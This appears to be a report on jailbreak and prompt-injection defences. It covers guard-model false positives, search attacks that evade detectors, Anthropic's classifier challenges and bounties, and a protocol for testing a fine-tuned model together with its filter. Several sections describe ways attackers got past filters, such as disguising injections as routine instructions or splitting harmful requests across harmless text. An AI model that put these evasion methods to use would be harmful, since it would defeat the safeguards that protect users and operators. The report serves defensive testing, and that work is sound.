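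Qwen3Guard-8B's false positive rate was 0% on the unambiguous prompts in *BELLS-O*, 8.8% in Young's test, and 18% in *AprielGuard*'s mixture, which includes questions chosen because they sound dangerous. An operator can get a more relevant figure by running the filter on its own past traffic and having people review a sample of the flagged prompts. When harmful prompts are rare, the share of all prompts that the filter flags closely approximates the false positive rate.

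## Do vendor safety models hold up against dynamic attacks?

Attacks that researchers optimised against three vendors' detectors evaded them more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard the company's own models, have resisted attacks for much longer, although testers eventually broke several versions. Vendors can retrain a filter on new attacks, but this helps most against attackers who reuse old attacks.

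### Four detectors under a search attack

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested included Meta's Prompt Guard, Google's hosted Model Armor, a detector from the security company Protect AI, and PIGuard, which did well on fixed injections in *BELLS-O*. Google does not publish Model Armor's design. The other three are small encoders that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Genetic search had an attack success rate above 90% against Prompt Guard, Model Armor and Protect AI's detector, and 71% against PIGuard. Meta's much better result for Prompt Guard 2 in AgentDojo came from fixed attacks.

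These figures come from prompt injection tasks, so they are not jailbreak rates. A planted instruction can look harmless, such as a request to move a file, but a jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer. That gives a filter more to detect, especially if it also checks the answer.

The search also received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Anyone who downloads Prompt Guard can compute this score, but a chatbot's user normally sees only whether the message went through. Human testers, who had limited feedback, still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting and hundreds across all the detectors, so the attacks did not depend entirely on the score.

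Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. This is consistent with Prompt Guard's high detection rates on fixed prompts.

The study did not include Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard, Nemotron Safety Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or the hosted filters from Amazon and Microsoft. Meta, OpenAI and the Qwen team do not report a dynamic test of their filters in the documentation described earlier. Most of these models are much larger than Prompt Guard and detect harmful content instead of attack wording, so the 90% figure does not apply to them. Their scores on fixed prompts also don't show that they would resist a dynamic attack.

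### What a detector cannot tell from a prompt alone

Many of the successful injections looked harmless and did not openly tell the model to ignore its user. One resembled an ordinary office rule about record-keeping. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector that reads such text out of context cannot flag it without also flagging many more harmless documents.

To see why, let A(x) be the share of attacks that consist of a text x, and H(x) the share of harmless documents that do. A detector that flags x gains A(x) in detection rate and adds H(x) to its false positive rate. The best it can do is to flag the texts with the highest ratio

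A(x) / H(x)

until it reaches the highest false positive rate the operator will accept. Well-known attacks have a high ratio because harmless documents rarely contain their wording. A dynamic attacker can lower the ratio by moving towards wording that harmless documents also use.

Suppose 2% of harmless documents contain routine instructions, and an attacker writes every injection to look just like them. A detector that uses only the text can catch all the attacks if it flags that 2% of harmless documents, or half the attacks if it flags 1%. With a million harmless documents a day, catching every attack would mean 20,000 false alarms a day. More training would not help, because the text does not contain the information needed to tell the attacks from the harmless documents.

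Context may reveal an attack. If the user asked only for a summary, an instruction in the document to delete a file is suspicious, however politely it is worded. A filter can detect this only if it sees both the request and the document. Similarly, a filter that checks a chatbot's answer together with the prompt can detect problems that neither would reveal alone, and Anthropic's later classifiers rely on this.

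### Constitutional Classifiers

#### From a written list to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a list in plain language of allowed and forbidden content. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry and common medicines. The team turns such a list into training data in five steps:

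1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests that cover every category on the list.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The team multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model reads descriptions of known attack techniques and writes new attacks, including long conversations.
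5. The team adds ordinary harmless requests and answers, then trains one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

The allowed categories are essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions on related subjects. When a new threat appears, the team can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The answer classifier predicts at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once its score passes a threshold. In practice, a single high score early on ends the answer irreversibly, so the later part of training uses the highest score so far instead of the current one.

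#### A bug bounty and an automated test

Anthropic's two main results come from different systems:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | Human testers, more than 3,000 hours | Synthetic jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | ASR of 86% without classifiers, 4.4% with them |
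| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computation | High, no figure given | 23.7% |

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful requests in a subject area. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one that could get past the prototype and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. About 183 people actively took part and submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

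Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading system instead of defeating the filter, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

The prototype resisted attacks but refused almost half of ordinary traffic, which few operators would accept. The later version was practical, refusing about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that was not statistically significant. However, its 4.4% ASR comes from fixed prompts, and Sharma and colleagues chose its thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset, which may make the result somewhat optimistic.

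They also tested different layers of defence on a sample of prompts from the bounty. The ASR was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% for the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first two figures are probably low because participants had reworded the questions so much that even an unprotected model often no longer gave the forbidden information. An improved version of these classifiers had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic and a lower ASR on the same prompts, but the participants had not designed their attacks for it.

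#### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its Constitutional Classifiers trained on chemical weapons. According to the company's post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it over a week. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was close to universal.

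Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them. The challenge was harder in another respect, because real attackers have more than a week.

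#### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found. Attackers could spread a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or get the model to disguise its answer so it made sense only alongside the prompt. The new design therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and answer together.

Attacks of this kind can also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. An attacker may therefore get past the filter and still receive a poor answer, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that better ones would reduce the model's capability less.

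Running a large classifier on every exchange was expensive, so the team added a cheap first check. The final system uses a linear probe, which calculates a score from the chat model's own internal state:

score = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at a given token, W and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a probability. On a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for even a small separate language model. During training, the team averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not cause a false alarm.

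If the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The team hired testers to attack four generations of the system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

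| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Compute cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computation. Its gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found only 14 vulnerabilities across the older and final systems. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the final system, given its share of the queries. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 version, but the older system in their own comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

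Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the older system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty programme also found none for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore evidence that one is hard to find, but it doesn't show that none exists.

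In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But Constitutional Classifiers are still the best-documented case of a filter that makes skilled attackers work for a long time. Other operators cannot assume the same protection, because the final version of the classifiers uses the internal state of the Claude model it guards and focuses on a few dangerous subjects.

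### Retraining as attacks change

A filter that works today may miss next year's jailbreaks even if nobody targets it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The team sampled ten a day, favouring popular or increasingly popular prompts, and paired each with a different harmful request.

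A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on the first month of data and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The model was then retrained every week on all the data up to that point, using either labels from people or its own labels. The table shows detection rates at two false positive rates.

| Training | Whole period, 1% false positives | Whole period, 0.1% false positives | Last month, 0.1% false positives |
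|---|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | – |
| Weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining reduced the detector's miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, and retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on human labels. The detector's own labels can be good enough when attacks change slowly. If it still recognises a slightly altered jailbreak, it can label it correctly, and retraining on that example helps it detect the next alteration.

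The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. Starting with only one week of human-labelled data, the retrained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. When it was retrained every two months instead of weekly, it caught 95.5%, no better than a detector that was never retrained. With human labels, the detection rates in these two cases were 99.8% and 99.6%.

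The comparison appears to have used the first version of Prompt Guard, which caught 86.9% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. Its developers had not trained it on this dataset, so the comparison favours the new detector. The roughly 3,000 prompts from the website also came from only 76 jailbreak templates, so a detector that retrains weekly will already have seen many of the following week's templates. The 99.7% rate therefore mostly reflects its ability to recognise jailbreaks in circulation.

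#### New kinds of attack

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. They also tested prompts from two automated search methods that were absent from the training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the continuously retrained detector caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

Self-labelling cannot fix this kind of failure. If the detector mistakes a new attack for a harmless prompt, it will add the wrong label to its training data and may become more confident in the mistake. A person or another system has to detect the attack first.

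Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, active monitoring, which judges a suspected jailbreak by its effects. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, a model separates the jailbreak wording from the request. The system then combines that wording with ten other harmful requests and labels the prompt a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two search methods. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks with a 1% false positive rate.

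Active monitoring acts too late to prevent the first harmful answer, and it misses jailbreaks that work for only one request. It is more useful for finding new attacks that people can check and add to the detector's training data.

#### A repair in June 2026

Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government restricted access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier within about two weeks, and this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

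The jailbreak's severity is disputed. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, says that the jailbreak apparently let researchers extract information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic answers that weaker public models could find the same software flaws and that the technique reached only the company's "safety margin", probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. A wider margin keeps attackers further from dangerous material but also blocks more legitimate work.

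The 99% figure is for a known technique, so it is a static result. Retraining can stop people from copying a published jailbreak and force its inventor to start again, but the inventor can still search for attacks against the new classifier. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded under that condition.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Customers may learn more from how long experts take to jailbreak a model than from whether they succeed, if determined experts eventually get past every filter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain harmful requests. The UK government describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

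Such figures apply only to the subjects a developer has chosen to defend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team (a group that attacks systems to test them) said that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The improvement came from investment in defences such as separate classifiers, not from a more capable model. A company that relies on such a model to refuse requests for help with fraud, for example, may get protection that an attacker can break in about 10 minutes.

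More recent reports also give times in hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

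*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) randomly combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 attacks and tested them on four leading products. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous subject areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
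|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

This test deliberately excludes dynamic attacks, so finding zero successes against GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict the institute's success against GPT-5.6, particularly since OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks before release. Even for random combinations, a result of zero successes in 1,000 tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

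Some harmful requests can succeed even without a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 resisted most of the attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, but some succeeded. Because all these tests were run on whole products, they do not show how much of the resistance comes from the filter and how much from the model's own refusals.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model is hard to compare between studies because it depends on the attackers' skill, tools and feedback, and on what counts as success. The effort of finding a jailbreak may also be a poor guide to the effort of using it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks has separate scores for how easily an attacker could obtain a technique and how much work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. It also scores how much new capability the technique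 provides and how many tasks it works on.

The value of that effort to the defender also depends on how quickly the vendor responds. Suppose an attacker needs s hours to find each new jailbreak, and each one works for w hours before the vendor blocks it. If the attacker starts a new search only when the old jailbreak stops working, the share of time with a working jailbreak is

w / (w + s)

If an attacker needs five hours to find a jailbreak and the vendor takes a week to fix each one, the attacker has a working jailbreak 97% of the time. If the search takes 100 hours and the vendor fixes each jailbreak within a day, that falls to 19%. But the vendor can fix only the jailbreaks it discovers, so one that an attacker keeps private and uses sparingly may work for much longer.

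## How should a fine-tuned model and its safety filter be tested together?

A tester should attack the fine-tuned model and its filter as one system, with the system prompt used in deployment. The system's attack success rate (ASR) can't be calculated from their separate scores, because the filter may mostly catch prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Changing the system prompt or the judge can also move the ASR by more than 50 percentage points.

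### Combining two failure rates

Suppose a fine-tuned model complies with 60% of a set of attack prompts, and a prompt filter misses 10% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, 6% of the prompts succeed (60% of 10%). At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries at a request has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

The exact relationship is

system ASR = P(filter misses) × P(model complies, given that the filter misses)

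The model's 60% is an average over all the prompts. Its rate on the prompts the filter missed could be lower, but it may well be higher, since a prompt that looks harmless can get past both the filter and the model.

| Model's behaviour on the prompts the filter misses | ASR, one try | ASR, ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all of them | 0% | 0% |
| Complies with 60% (unrelated failures) | 6% | 46% |
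| Complies with 80% | 8% | 57% |
| Complies with all of them | 10% | 65% |

The last column assumes that every request is equally easy to get past the model and the filter. If the successes all come from a fixed weakness that the two share, extra tries don't help the attacker.

A correlation coefficient is a poor summary of the overlap. If m is the model's compliance rate, f the filter's miss rate and ρ the correlation between the two failures,

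system ASR = mf + ρ × √(m(1 − m) × f(1 − f))

In the example, ρ is only 0.27 even when the model complies with every prompt that the filter misses, because rates of 60% and 10% are too far apart to allow a higher correlation. A tester might therefore call the correlation weak even though the overlap is the largest possible at these rates.

Overlap between the model's failures and the filter's also changes how much harm customisation appears to do. Suppose the original model complied with 10% of the prompts. If the failures were unrelated, the filter would reduce that to 1%, and customisation would raise the system's ASR sixfold, to 6%. But if the original model complied with exactly the prompts that the filter misses, the system's ASR would be 10% both before and after customisation, although the model's own compliance rate rose to 60%.

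These sums apply to a filter on prompts, because a filter on answers may have a different miss rate for each model.

### Measured results with a filter attached

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, attached Meta's Llama Guard to two chat models and ran 13 attacks, using requests from HarmBench. They report the share of successful attacks that the filter removed. Applying those shares to the original success rates gives the ASR with the filter in place:

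| Attack | Mistral 7B, without and with filter | Llama 3 8B, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based random search | 91.0%; 0.5% | 97.0%; 0.0% |
| PAIR (attacker model) | 79.5%; 60.0% | 37.0%; 37.0% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 76.0%; 59.9% | 68.0%; 32.9% |
| Rewriting inside another task | 91.0%; 37.0% | 66.0%; 48.0% |
| Cipher | 68.0%; 7.0% | 20.5%; 16.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 61.9%; 20.8% | 41.6%; 17.2% |

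Llama 3 looks much safer than Mistral when the models are tested without a filter. Adding the filter shrinks the average gap from about 20 points to fewer than 4, and makes Mistral the safer choice against the cipher and rewriting attacks. Someone who picked a model by its score without the filter and then added the filter could have picked the less safe one for those attacks.

The cipher attack gives the clearest sign of overlapping failures. It does not adapt to its target, so both models should have received much the same prompts, and the filter should have given much the same verdicts. If each attack used 200 requests, which fits the rates, 32 prompts got past both the filter and Llama 3, but only 14 got past both the filter and Mistral, even though Mistral without the filter complied with more than three times as many prompts as Llama 3 did.

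Llama Guard is a fine-tuned Llama model, so it may share blind spots with Llama 3, but the other attacks give little support for this. The filter blocked a smaller share of successful jailbreaks on Llama 3 than on Mistral in 8 of the 13 attacks, which is close to an even split. The rates are also totals, so they do not show which prompts got past both the model and the filter.

In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Vicuna 7B with and without Meta's Prompt Guard filter. The filter lowered the average success rate of 19 attacks from 51% to 22%. It cut PAIR's success rate from 74% to 1%, but that of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search only from 72% to 69%. Llama Guard stopped nearly all of the random search attacks but few or none of the PAIR attacks.

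The two filters therefore seem to have different weaknesses, and an operator might gain by using both. The evidence is rough, because the studies used different models and requests. Chen and colleagues averaged their figures without the filter over 19 judges, but in their main results they do not name the judge for the figures with it. An attacker who can search against both filters may defeat the combination, as Nasr and colleagues found with several detectors.

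### The system prompt

Most jailbreak tests use a model in its default state, but companies usually give a deployed model a role and some instructions. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference affects robustness. They ran three attacks on seven models in the default state, saved the resulting prompts, and then sent the same prompts to each model under five system prompts that don't mention safety. Each system prompt describes one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

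The test used 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as judge. The attacks were PAIR, the score-based random search and AutoDAN, a genetic search that needs access to the weights. Each cell shows the ASR in the default state, then the lowest and highest ASR under the five system prompts.

| Model | PAIR | Random search | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4%; 0–8% | 2%; 10–58% | 16%; 16–18% |
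| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0%; 0–14% | 14%; 6–38% | 0%; 0–10% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0%; 4–6% | 88%; 72–84% | 0%; 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4%; 2–12% | 90%; 38–86% | 54%; 2–58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8%; 12–18% | 92%; 90–96% | 86%; 76–90% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 16%; 12–26% | 98%; 92–100% | 8%; 8–20% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36%; 26–40% | 96%; 94–98% | 82%; 82–86% |

The largest change was on Llama 2 7B, where the conscientiousness prompt raised the random search attack's success rate from 2% to 58% (from 1 to 29 of 50 requests). On Llama 3.1, the agreeableness prompt cut AutoDAN's success rate from 54% to 2%. No trait was reliably safe or dangerous. With the conscientiousness prompt, the random search attack succeeded on only 14% of requests to Llama 2 13B.

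At least one system prompt raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, a result Park and colleagues emphasise. But in 9 of those 18, the highest of the five results was only one or two requests above the default. The highest of five results will often exceed a single result by that much by chance, so the figure of 18 overstates how common large effects are.

Ordinary job descriptions also had large effects. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts that users had shared online and tested them on the two Llama 2 models with the random search. On the 7B model, all 15 raised the ASR, from 2% to between 10% (executive assistant) and 86% (creative writing coach). On the 13B model, where the default ASR was 14%, the results ranged from 4% (performance engineer) to 64% (philosophy tutor). The data analyst role gave 74% on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, so a developer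 could not have guessed the effect from the role.

When the team tested ten paraphrases of each personality prompt on Llama 2 13B, the traits kept the same order, but the paraphrases of every prompt averaged 6 to 17 points higher than the original wording. A company that lightly edits its system prompt could therefore change its model's robustness without noticing.

The effect seems to involve the internal states linked to refusal. For Llama 2 13B, the team trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. The classifier ranked successful attacks above failed ones about 97% of the time. Its average score also correlated strongly with the ASR across the default and the five personality prompts (0.94), but less strongly across role prompts it had not been trained on (0.61). The team does not claim that these states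 cause the change.

#### Limits of the design

The 2% starting point is a weak measure of Llama 2 7B's robustness, because Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% attack success on the same model with their own tuned version of the random search. The saved prompts in Park and colleagues' test probably came from a poor search, and the system prompt then made some of them work.

The headline result also did not appear on two other sets of requests, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. Llama 2 7B's attack success rate stayed at 0% on both under every system prompt. The responses were scored by a keyword judge, which usually overcounts successes, so the judge alone probably doesn't explain the zeros. Llama 2 13B's rate did vary on both sets, for example between 7% and 50% on MaliciousInstruct.

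All seven models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, none had a filter, and the attacks were not adapted to the new system prompts. An attack search run against the deployed prompt could succeed more often than these figures suggest. The study gives good reason to test with the real system prompt, but it doesn't predict how much the results would change for a current product.

### Judges that disagree

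*PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges in a benchmark of 49 models and 19 attacks. Three were language models with identical instructions, and the fourth was a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The three language-model judges agreed moderately with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 to 0.45. The rule's kappa with any of them was at most 0.13.

For example, suppose two judges each mark 10 of 100 answers as harmful, and 5 of those answers are the same. The judges agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but kappa is 0.44, and each judge confirms only half of the successful attacks that the other reports.

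Disagreement between judges can be larger than the differences between the systems being tested. Chen and colleagues had 19 judges score the answers that PAIR obtained from Vicuna 7B. The ASR was 97% with GPT-5 as the judge, 94% with Llama Guard 3, 18% with HarmBench's classifier and 2% with ShieldGemma. For AutoDAN, the ASR was between 49% and 51% with all 19 judges. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge is named, and the choice of judge matters more for some attacks than for others.

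A tester should never use the deployed filter as the judge. A safety model that scores answers it has already passed will normally classify them all as safe, so the system's measured attack success rate will be 0% whatever the answers contain. A judge built on the same base model as the filter could cause a milder form of this error.

When people have checked a sample of the judge's labels, the tester can reverse the earlier formula for the recorded ASR. If r is the recorded ASR, c the judge's catch rate on harmful answers and w its error rate on harmless ones,

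estimated ASR = (r − w) / (c − w)

Park and colleagues compared their GPT-4 judge with three experts on 100 answers. The judge caught 33 of 38 harmful answers (c = 86.8%) and wrongly marked 3 of 62 harmless ones as harmful (w = 4.8%). Correcting for these errors raises a recorded ASR of 58% to about 65%. A recorded ASR of 2% is below w, so there may have been no successful attacks. The correction's accuracy depends on the human-labelled sample, and the original and customised models each need their own sample.

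### Partial answers and useful answers

Most judges count an answer as either a success or a failure, but a model may refuse and still give away part of what the user wanted. A filter that stops an answer halfway can have the same effect. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, scored 3,312 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four levels:

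| Level | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full refusal | 0 |
| 1 | Refusal that reveals some details | 0.33 |
| 2 | Most of the requested information | 0.67 |
| 3 | Full compliance | 1 |

For the same answers, counting only level 3 as a success gave an ASR of 22.6%, averaging the weights gave 52.7%, and counting both levels 2 and 3 gave about 64%. Level 2 made up about 42% of the answers and accounted for nearly all of the difference between the first two figures.

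The weighted figure may not be the most accurate. It treats each step up the scale as adding the same amount of harm, but there is no evidence that it does. The judge was also given the category of harm instead of the original request, so it could not check whether an answer gave the attacker what they had asked for. Many of the test prompts seemed to have a legitimate purpose, and some level 2 answers may have been ordinary educational material. Claude Sonnet 4 was both judge and target, though its labels matched human labels on 91 of 100 answers. The safest course is to publish the share of answers at each level and let readers choose a cutoff.

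A jailbroken model may give a complete answer that is wrong. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions from five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Losses were larger on questions that need reasoning than on those that mainly need recall.

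These losses are probably lower than a typical attacker would see, because the team asked each question in ten ways and kept the best-scoring one for each jailbreak and benchmark. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than a long practical task. Some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40% in an early experiment on such a task, which used a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing. Still, a one-third loss leaves a small model with two-thirds of its accuracy, so an operator can't assume that a jailbroken answer is useless. A company can check this safely by applying a jailbreak to ordinary questions from its own field and grading the answers.

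### A test protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for a company that has customised a model and plans to put a filter in front of it:

1. Test the original and customised models side by side, each with and without the filter. Send the same fixed prompts to both models and keep the result for every prompt. The tester can run each model once without the filter, save the prompts and answers, and then apply the filter to the saved text.
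2. Repeat the customisation with several random seeds, since Fraser and colleagues saw results differ by nine points between seeds. This shows whether the training method weakens refusals in general. The version that will actually go to users still needs the full test.
3. Use the deployed system prompt word for word, along with a few paraphrases. Repeat at least the fixed tests whenever the prompt changes.
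4. Include both public jailbreak prompts and newly written ones that the developers of the model and filter cannot have seen. Report them separately, and have more than one person decide whether each new request is harmful under the company's own policy.
5. Run a dynamic attack against the complete system. State the query budget for each request, the feedback that the attacker receives and any helper models. Give repeated plain requests the same budget, to show how much the search adds. Prompts from a search against the model alone are only transferred attacks once the filter is in place.
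6. Choose the judge before seeing any results, and have people label a random sample of answers from each set-up. Report the levels of harm as well as a single ASR.
7. Run the system on a sample of the company's own harmless traffic, since false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones there. Count the filter's false alarms and the model's refusals separately.
8. Give a 95% interval for every rate.

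The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near zero. If p is the observed rate, n the number of requests and z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Successes | Observed ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0–3.7% |
| 6 of 100 | 6% | 2.8–12.5% |
| 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5–10.2% |
| 60 of 1,000 | 6% | 4.7–7.6% |

In the earlier example, the system ASR was 6% if the model's and filter's failures were unrelated and 10% if they overlapped completely. The interval for 12 successes in 200 requests includes both values, so the tester needs the saved results, not just the total, to determine which case applies. A filter that misses 10% of 200 prompts misses 20, and the tester can count how many of those 20 the model complied with.

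Saved results also make the comparison between the original and customised models more sensitive, because the tester can look only at the prompts whose results changed. If 15 changed and 12 of those worked only on the customised model, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time.

For all these calculations, n should be the number of separate requests. An attack that tries 20 prompts on each of 50 requests has a sample of 50, not 1,000, because attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together.
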